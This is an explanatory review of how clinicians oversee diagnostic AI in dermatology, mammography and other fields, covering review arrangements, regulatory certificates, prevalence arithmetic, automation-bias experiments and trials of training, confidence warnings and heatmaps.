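# Human Review of Diagnostic AI in Medicine, and How It Weakens as the Tools Move Online and Spread

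## What it means for a clinician to review a diagnostic AI

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a medical image or other test result and returns a suggestion about disease, such as that a mole looks like melanoma, a mammogram looks normal, or a retina needs a specialist's attention. Health services have adopted it largely because they have more images than their qualified staff can read. For example, UK family doctors refer about 1.2 million people a year to dermatologists, while a 2021 review counted 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies in the English health service. These figures come from the *Committee discussion* on AI for suspected skin cancer by England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

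The usual safeguard against the software's mistakes is a clinician who looks at its output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, though it considers this a poor failsafe. "Review" can mean several quite different jobs, and evidence about one often doesn't apply to another.

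### One mole, four arrangements

Suppose a woman shows her family doctor a mole that has changed shape. The doctor refers her to a clinic, where a nurse photographs the mole through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for skin, and uploads the picture.

In a clinician-first arrangement, a dermatologist studies the photograph and forms an opinion before opening the AI's result. She may change her mind if the result differs from her opinion, but she has an independent judgement to compare it with.

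With AI advice, the dermatologist sees the AI's result alongside the photograph before deciding, so nobody learns what they would have concluded without it. One example is Moleanalyzer pro, a skin-imaging product that, according to NICE's *The technologies*, gives clinicians extra information to help them decide on a biopsy.

In checked clearance, an AI first performs triage, sorting cases that need a specialist from those that do not. It flags suspicious moles for a dermatologist and labels the rest benign. A clinician then checks each mole labeled benign before the patient hears that she can go. This check is a second read, a clinician's review of a case that an AI or another clinician has already assessed. The reviewer looks only for a reason not to clear the mole, which is a narrower task than diagnosing it.

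Unchecked clearance uses the same sorting without the second read. If the AI labels the woman's mole benign, she leaves the urgent cancer pathway with her result and advice on when to come back, and no clinician has assessed the picture. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, can be used in either clearance arrangement, with or without a second read.

"Human in the loop" means that a person must review each AI output before it takes effect. The phrase covers clinician-first reading, AI advice and checked clearance, which is one reason patients learn so little from it. Under unchecked clearance, the software is an autonomous AI because its result stands, in some or all cases, without a clinician having looked at them. DERM is autonomous only for the moles it clears, since a dermatologist still sees the ones it flags.

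An autonomous system may still have a human "on the loop", meaning that staff watch its overall performance and can step in. The Berlin company Vara, whose software has European certification to report some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them, describes such a monitoring system. It tracks cancer detection rates, recall rates and changes in the X-ray equipment at each site, and returns a site to full radiologist reading when these measures move outside set limits. This monitoring can reveal that a clinic has begun to miss too many cancers, but it does not catch the individual cancers that the software misses, as a second read is meant to do.

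Sources use these terms differently. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* counts as human-on-the-loop a system that passes uncertain cases to staff and has them review selected actions shortly afterwards, so some individual review remains. The American Medical Association (AMA), whose billing taxonomy sorts medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, divides the autonomous kind into three levels. At the lowest level, a physician must still act before the AI's conclusion has any effect, while at the highest, the AI starts treatment and a physician must take the initiative to contest it. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues argue that "autonomous" and "decision support" are regions of a continuum, because every such tool works inside a larger system of people. That is a fair point, but for the woman with the mole, whether a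 clinician looked at her picture is still a yes-or-no question.

### What a certificate covers

A maker generally has to satisfy a regulator's rules before it can sell diagnostic software, and those rules apply to a stated use. In Europe, a manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that its product meets EU law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent certification body must first examine the evidence. EU rules sort devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with class III receiving the strictest scrutiny. DERM holds a class III certificate.

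In the United States, the FDA makes the decision. Strictly, clearance means that the agency accepts a device as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Devices with no such predecessor take a different route, and the riskiest need full approval. News reports tend to use "cleared" more loosely. For instance, Clinical Trials Arena reports that the FDA cleared DermaSensor, a skin cancer detection device, in January 2024, after a study of more than 1,000 patients in which its sensitivity was 96% across 224 skin cancers.

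Hospitals don't have to use a product in the most automated way its certificate allows. NHS England's guidance, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, lets them move DERM to autonomous use once they have local confidence in how they run it, but keeps the second read for patients with black or brown skin while evidence on them is limited. Most duties of human oversight come from outside device regulation. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes that the EU's device regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight. The EU's AI Act does have one.

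### How many cancers a reviewer would meet

Whether a second read of cleared cases is worth a clinician's time depends on how many of them are cancers, which can be estimated from the test's sensitivity and specificity and the disease's prevalence. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease.

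Of every 1,000 people in the UK whose doctors urgently refer them for suspected skin cancer, about 60 (6%) have it. This example assumes that the AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. These figures are realistic for DERM, which had a sensitivity of 94% to 97% and a specificity of 70% to 73% in most of the studies NICE considered, although one study found a specificity of only 45%.

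| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the case | 57 | 282 | 339 |
| AI clears the case | 3 | 658 | 661 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

About one in six of the flagged cases is a cancer, compared with three of the 661 cleared cases, or roughly one in 220. A clinician who checked 40 cleared cases a day would see a cancer every five or six working days, and one who approved all 661 without opening any pictures would be right 658 times. So even consistent agreement with the AI is very weak evidence that a reviewer is paying attention.

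The same table shows how an AI can have a high "accuracy in ruling out cancer" and still miss cancers. Of the 661 people this AI clears, 658 (99.5%) are free of cancer, but it misses one in every twenty people who have cancer. The first figure is high mostly because the disease is rare. If a clinic cleared people by tossing a coin, 94% of those it cleared would be free of cancer. One respondent in the consultation on NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* credited Skin Analytics with a proven accuracy of 99.85%. If that number means the share of cleared cases that are benign, it would correspond to one missed cancer among the 661 here instead of three. That would be a real improvement, but it is hard to see from the difference between 99.5% and 99.85%.

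Prevalence matters as much to the reviewer as the quality of the software. If the same AI were used where only 6 people in 1,000 have skin cancer, as might happen if worried people photographed their own moles, a reviewer would go through about 2,300 cleared cases to find each cancer the AI had missed. Cancer would also be rarer among the flagged cases, at about one in 53.

### The reasons for having a clinician look

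The most obvious reason for a clinician to review the AI's results is to catch errors. NICE's external assessors estimated that, if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, a second read could raise it to around 98%. That improvement would catch about two of the three missed cancers in the table. To achieve it, the reviewer would have to look at 661 photographs, and would wrongly overturn the AI's correct result for some benign moles, sending those patients on unnecessarily.

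Clinicians may also know things about the patient that the software does not. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, gives the patient's context as one of the main arguments for keeping people involved in medical decisions. Clinical experts told NICE that a dermatologist who meets the patient can examine the whole body and find other lesions, though they conceded that current staffing makes this impractical. The argument is much stronger when the doctor sees the patient in person and can ask, for example, when a mole began to change. A dermatologist who gives a second read remotely has never met the patient and may have little beyond the photograph that the AI has already processed.

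Human review also affects who is responsible for a decision. In radiology, it keeps responsibility for the final reading with the radiologist, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*. Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an unaided judgement belongs to an identifiable licensed clinician, while responsibility for an algorithm's output spreads across its developers, the institutions that deploy it and the people who use it. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, wanted a human in the loop in health care "to ensure accountability and contextual understanding", but accepted that lower-stakes systems might run on their own.

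Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that requiring a clinician to review everything shifts responsibility for the software's safety from its developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to needless and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it must document and justify the choice, and risks liability for a delayed diagnosis if the algorithm turns out to be right.

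Human review also matters somewhat for patients' trust. In evaluators' interviews about DERM, several people said that a professional's review helped them accept the AI. Lay members of NICE's committee worried that people cleared by software alone would not believe the result and would go back to their family doctor. If many did, much of the time saved would be lost.

A reviewer can serve these purposes only under certain conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen that lists four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A clinician who has all four may still accept a wrong result because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists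 first studied in pilots.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The idea comes from research on cockpits where computers had taken over jobs such as planning fuel-efficient routes and detecting malfunctions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested professional pilots in simulated flights, traced the bias to a mental shortcut in which people act on the machine's cues instead of finding and weighing the relevant information themselves. The bias causes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong machine advice, as when a dermatologist cuts out a plainly harmless mole because the AI flagged it. It also causes errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not point it out. Omission is the main danger in checked clearance, because every cancer in the cases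 under review is one the software failed to flag.

In a laboratory experiment described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulator and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students with only the instruments. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

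Excessive faith in the aid probably does not explain these students' mistakes, because they relied on it even though they underestimated its reliability (they guessed about 82%, and the true figure was 94%). Over the whole session, they still did better than the students without it, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. An aid can therefore mislead people when it fails and still be worth having. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the same trade-off with higher stakes. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.

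The problem well predates the current generation of AI. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), trainee doctors read a heart tracing, some with a mistaken computer interpretation attached. The mistake did not change how they interpreted the tracing, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. The study used a single tracing, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that testing only whether doctors read an image correctly could miss part of the harm.

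Breast screening supplied an early case of omission. Computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's systems, marked possible abnormalities on mammograms. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 film readers used the computer's output to examine 60 cases, which included an unusual number of cancers the computer had missed. A separate group of 19 readers saw the same films without the output. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on any mammogram, readers with the computer made the right decision on 33% of the cancers it had left unmarked, compared with 54% for readers without it.

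The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they designed the comparison only after the first group's results surprised them. The computer also missed two-thirds of the cancers in the set, which is far worse than anything a clinic would use. The researchers told readers to follow a clinician-first order, examining the films in the normal way before looking at the computer's marks. But readers recorded their findings on printouts that already carried the marks, and nothing made them commit to an opinion before seeing them.

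## Reading experiments in which the AI was wrong

Since that 2004 study, researchers have run similar tests with newer software, or with invented advice that they presented as an AI's. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a much-cited 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. The scale sorts breast findings from 1 (normal) to 5 (very probably cancer), and the category largely decides what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

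RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience but included only five people, compared with 11 in each of the other groups.

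Nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how the radiologists would have done alone. The gap in accuracy probably reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a wrong decision about the patient, since categories 1 and 2 both mean that nothing worrying is there. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it, with an error rate well above that of systems in clinical use. For these reasons Sánchez treats the experiment as proof that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, not as an estimate of how much harm such advice does in screening.

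Incorrect advice may mislead physicians even when they don't think it comes from an AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label.

A team led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan used subtler errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI's recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had secretly shifted by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). In another 180 readings they formed their own opinion first, and in 61 (34%) they gave up a correct opinion for the AI's wrong one. This is a problem for the clinician-first arrangement, because the radiologists were misled about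 as often as when they saw the AI's advice first. Heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates.

### How far experience protects a reader

The sharpest contrast between junior and senior doctors comes from a study in Ankara. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast cases without images. ChatGPT wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked and edited them. Each case included an "AI estimated malignancy risk", which was a sensible figure in one version of the survey and 33 to 80 percentage points away from that figure in the other. For each case, the residents chose between a biopsy, more imaging, short-term follow-up and ordinary annual screening.

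In malignant cases, residents in their first three years of training chose the right plan 92% of the time when the AI's estimate was sensible and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did not show this drop. They chose correctly 88% of the time with a sensible estimate and 96% with a wrong one. Each percentage is based on about 25 answers, so the junior residents' drop was from roughly 23 right answers to 12.

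The juniors had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often acted on them anyway. Their median confidence in them was 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the sensible ones. The seniors gave the wrong estimates a 1. The juniors may have known too little to act on their doubts, since it is hard for reviewers to notice an AI's mistake when they couldn't have made the diagnosis alone. Even with a sensible estimate, the juniors placed malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group only 44% of the time.

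Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in Munich, studied real errors made by a commercial product. For *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, they collected 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels from a local practice that routinely used the software. In half of them, the software had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Unlike the Cologne and Ankara experiments, this design shows what each reader thought of the same vessel without the mark.

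The three least experienced readers, residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, rated the spots the AI had wrongly marked as aneurysms as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. They recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots with the AI and nine without it. The three board-certified neuroradiologists rated the spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. But the residents also gained most from the AI. Their sensitivity for real aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%, while the senior readers had little room to improve.

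Even the senior readers might resist the AI's mistakes less outside the laboratory. Some of the more experienced ones told Kim and colleagues that in practice they might order a follow-up for a finding they thought very unlikely, just to avoid legal trouble. The patient would then have an extra scan even though the doctor had spotted the AI's mistake.

Knowledge of the specialty seems to matter for skin lesions too. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot, 50 family doctors judged skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI. Right advice raised their share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the advice was wrong, only 10% of the doctors correctly disagreed. Those who knew some dermatology did better. By contrast, the 223 dermatologists in an experiment by Küper and colleagues, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on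 AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, relied more on right advice than on wrong advice and relied little on the AI overall, according to *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. In that paper's own later experiment, the participants were mostly nurses, and they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations.

So experience helps, though not equally everywhere, and the groups behind this conclusion are tiny. In Milan, when the AI's advice came first, the most experienced pair followed wrong advice in 30% of the altered cases, compared with 42% for the least experienced pair. As AI spreads beyond specialist clinics, the people who check its output there are likely to resemble the family doctors and junior residents more than the neuroradiologists.

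### Readers who distrusted the machine

An experiment in Strasbourg suggests the opposite. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) imitated a screening programme in which two people read each mammogram. The first reader, either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI called Breast-SlimView, drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read the mammograms of all 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and could accept the boxes, dismiss them or add their own. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the boxes came from the AI or a human, and whether the second reader knew which.

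If second readers deferred to machines, the AI's errors should have survived more often than the radiologists' errors. The opposite happened. Once the researchers had allowed for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI as after a human. They attribute this to second readers overturning the AI's mistakes more readily, above all its false alarms. Knowing the source strengthened the effect. Second readers made corrections in 19.1% of cases when they knew that the first reader was the AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't. (These seem to be shares of all the AI's readings, including those that needed no correction.)

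This is strong evidence that deference is not automatic, because random allocation makes it unlikely that the AI was given different kinds of patients. But distrust may not fully explain the result. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, the AI had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers, so it raised many more false alarms, and some of those were easy to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of its marks on large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. The statistical analysis accounted for whether the first reading was wrong, but not for how obvious the mistake was. The second readers had also studied a one-page summary of the AI's common failures, which many clinicians never receive. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports the same weakness elsewhere. Of the 21 readers surveyed,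 12 complained that their AI flagged too many calcifications, and most said that they only "somewhat trusted" it.

The distrust also led second readers to dismiss cancers that the AI had correctly marked. This happened in 13 readings, and never with a cancer that a human first reader had marked. The AI and the radiologists had almost the same sensitivity on their own (83.6% and 84.3%), but after the second reading it was 85.2% with the AI first and 90.7% with a human first. Overall accuracy was also lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%). Sossavi and colleagues calculate that, if 0.6% of breasts had cancer, as in ordinary screening, putting the AI first would mean recalling 208 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 168.

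Most of that shortfall reflects the AI's low specificity, which a different threshold could change. The 13 dismissals of real cancers would be harder to prevent this way, because a reader who has learned to expect false alarms from a program will sometimes mistake a real cancer for one. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues raise the same worry about confident senior doctors, whose resistance to wrong advice may also make them dismiss correct advice.

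### Why a missed cancer is harder to catch than a false alarm

The Strasbourg second readers were better at removing false alarms than at finding cancers the first reader had missed. Counting AI and human first readers together, they overturned 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but recovered only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). They also dismissed 13 correct detections, so the second reading added only seven overall. These figures count readings, and four people read each case, so the same tumour can be counted more than once.

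Mammogram readers in Nottingham were less likely to spot cancers that an AI had missed when they read with the AI than when they read alone. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. On 14 normal mammograms where the AI had raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Everyone read unaided first, so memory or practice could have affected the second reading, but either would more likely have helped readers find the cancers than made them miss more.

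The AI's scores may help explain the odd result that a false alarm from the AI made readers less likely to raise one themselves. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read alone, but only two did so with the AI. The AI's marks on that mammogram had scores of only 10 and 35 out of 100, and readers could well find a low score next to a doubtful area reassuring.

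When the AI raises a false alarm, the reviewer can examine the marked spot, recognise a harmless calcium deposit, for example, and move on. A missed cancer has no mark, or a mark in the wrong place. To catch it, she has to search that entire image and every normal one as though the AI had not been there, because she can't tell in advance which images contain a missed cancer. This takes up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

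The eye tracking fits this account, though the differences were small. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and his co-authors took this as a sign of reduced search effort. Searching less can be useful when the AI is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is an efficient way to search, but it could lead them to miss a cancer outside the suspicious areas.

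Expectations also matter. Many of the Munich radiologists assumed a commercial program must have high sensitivity, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the radiologists would have caught an aneurysm the program missed.

Radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, even without AI. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. People who seldom find what they are looking for tend to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they report it. Cancer is also rare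 in a second read of cases the AI has cleared, because the AI has already removed most of the cancers, including nearly all of the obvious ones.

Reading speed also affects accuracy. *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya and colleagues, 2015) reports a pilot in which five radiologists made major misses in six of 60 CT readings at their normal pace and in 16 of 60 when they read about twice as fast. Sánchez adds that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. The experiments with AI were not designed to vary time pressure, but they show where readers save time when they are free to choose. In Munich, the average reading took 136 seconds with the AI and 179 without. In Nottingham, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms where the AI had marked nothing and 34 seconds on those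 with four or more marks. Some of that difference is time spent checking the marks, but a hurried reviewer will probably hurry most over the images that the AI has left unmarked.

### What a laboratory error rate can tell a clinic

All of these experiments had a much higher rate of AI errors than a working clinic would see. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms in Cologne and Milan, and for 28 of the 60 in Nottingham. By contrast, only three of the 661 cases cleared by the skin-lesion AI described earlier were cancers. Researchers need the high rates because otherwise ten readers would have to work through thousands of images to see a handful of mistakes. The experiments can therefore show only how readers respond when the AI is wrong, and estimates of how often it is wrong have to come from other sources.

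Suppose that a dermatologist working alone would catch 71% of the three skin cancers the AI misses, and that seeing the AI's result first cuts this to 39%, as it did in Nottingham. About one more cancer would then be missed for every 1,000 people referred. That is serious for the person concerned, but the fall of 32 percentage points applies only to the few cancers the AI misses, not to all cancers.

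The same arithmetic casts doubt on the benefits planners expect from a second read. To lift DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, as NICE's assessors expected, reviewers would have to catch around three in five of the cancers it misses. At the Strasbourg rate of 38%, sensitivity would reach only about 97%. This is a rough check at best, because assessing moles differs from reading mammograms, but neither Strasbourg nor Nottingham gives much support to the 98% figure.

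It is hard to know whether wrong AI results influence readers more or less in a clinic than in an experiment. Frequent errors can put people on their guard. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave radiographers and students an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations, and their trust in it fell during the study. A doctor whose AI has been right for months gets no such warning. A test set full of cancers may also keep readers more alert than routine work does, as Sossavi and colleagues acknowledge. Both points suggest that the problem is worse in clinics than in experiments. On the other hand, readers in experiments are not responsible for a patient, and they often lack the earlier scans and clinical notes that might have contradicted the AI.

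Results look milder when researchers don't alter the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents in Craiova, Romania, reconsider their own readings with a commercial AI tool. The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings, and they identified 82.3% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72.0%. Some of the gain may come from the second look itself, since nobody reread the images without the AI. The AI's advice was also good in most cases, so the average could hide a good deal of harm in the few where it was not.

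For false alarms, reading experiments may be closer to clinical practice than their error rates suggest. Kim and colleagues considered an aneurysm detection program with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, used in a population where 2% of people have an aneurysm. In every 1,000 scans, it would correctly flag about 18 people, wrongly flag about 162 and miss about two. A radiologist who checked its results every day would get constant practice at dismissing false alarms, but almost none at catching aneurysms the program missed.

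## Trials of training and warnings for doctors who use AI

If routine work gives doctors little practice at catching an AI's rarer mistakes, hospitals might compensate by teaching them about AI's weaknesses, warning them when a particular result looks doubtful, showing them the AI's reasons, or having them record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly in small experiments.

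### Twenty hours of training

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi in Lahore tested whether doctors who have studied AI still follow its bad advice. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the team recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) that they could consult or ignore. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

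Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next diagnostic steps. Doctors who received advice containing the errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For doctors' first-ranked diagnosis, the averages were 76.1% and 90.5%. The scoring rules that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial give half marks for a reasonable alternative, so these averages aren't quite the shares of patients diagnosed correctly.

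The averages understate the damage from a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the whole loss came from the other three cases, it was about 23 points on each.

So doctors could still be misled after taking the course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without the chatbot. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the 14 points as a loss relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group had ChatGPT's unaltered advice. As in the Cologne experiment, the gap therefore combines the harm from altered advice with the loss of help from unaltered advice.

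That help can be large. In an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained doctors scored 71.4% with access to a chatbot and 42.6% without. The chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so those doctors probably ignored a lot of correct advice. A course that taught doctors only to distrust AI could easily lead them to ignore more good advice.

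Other attempts to change doctors' attitudes have achieved little. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists graded 15 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. They saw a suggested grade for each breast, which they believed came from a real AI, and eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some of the radiologists had first watched a video about AI's potential, its pitfalls, or both. None of the videos made a significant difference, but the researchers had split the radiologists into seven groups, so they could have detected only a large effect. Overall, radiologists chose the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

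### A traffic light for the AI's advice

General caution doesn't help a doctor decide which results to doubt. The Lahore group therefore tested a warning that changes from case to case in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For all the doctors, the advice on three cases contained serious planted errors. One group of doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a red, orange or green light.

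Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each produced a confidence score for the advice, and the average set the colour of the rating. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange meant it was above that level but below 100%. Green required full confidence from all three models. The standard safety warnings stayed on the screen even when the rating was green.

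Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings probably help, but the benefit could be slight. Because the same doctors saw both the general accuracy figure and the light, it's unclear which one raised their scores.

A warning light can be wrong, showing green for bad advice or red for good advice. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't show how doctors fared when the light was wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 experiments and deployments, describes a study in which telling clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when it appeared highly certain. We would expect this if a false green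 light reassures people.

False green lights may also be more common in practice than in the trial. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, and a model has a fair chance of detecting a mistake that it would not have made itself. ChatGPT's own mistakes are harder to detect, because one of the three raters is the model that gave the advice, and the other two may be prone to some of the same errors.

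Even an imperfect warning might be worth having. In the earlier example, the AI cleared 661 moles, three of which were cancers. If a second AI put warnings on two of those cancers and on 5% of the benign moles, the dermatologist would have 35 warnings to look into. The third cancer would be one of 626 moles without a warning, and she would have more reason than before to hurry past it. But with no warnings at all, a reviewer would find only about one of the three cancers at the Strasbourg rate of 38%.

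### Showing the AI's reasons

An explanation could let the doctor judge the AI's advice herself, without a second machine. The FDA has called for medical AI to be transparent enough for clinicians to review its logic. Malcom and Smith note this in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account of the largest experiment on the question.

In the experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients had acute respiratory failure. They had each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray. They assessed two patients alone, three with a reasonably accurate AI and three with an AI the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.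 Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the AI's rating was based on.

| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured against the 73.0% accuracy that clinicians achieved alone, so the 11.3-point drop means they did worse with the AI than without it. Adding heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, which could easily be chance. Yet some heatmaps clearly highlighted the wrong feature, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have known how to interpret this, since two-thirds of the participants were unaware that an AI could be systematically biased, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Training and explanations might work better together here than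 separately.

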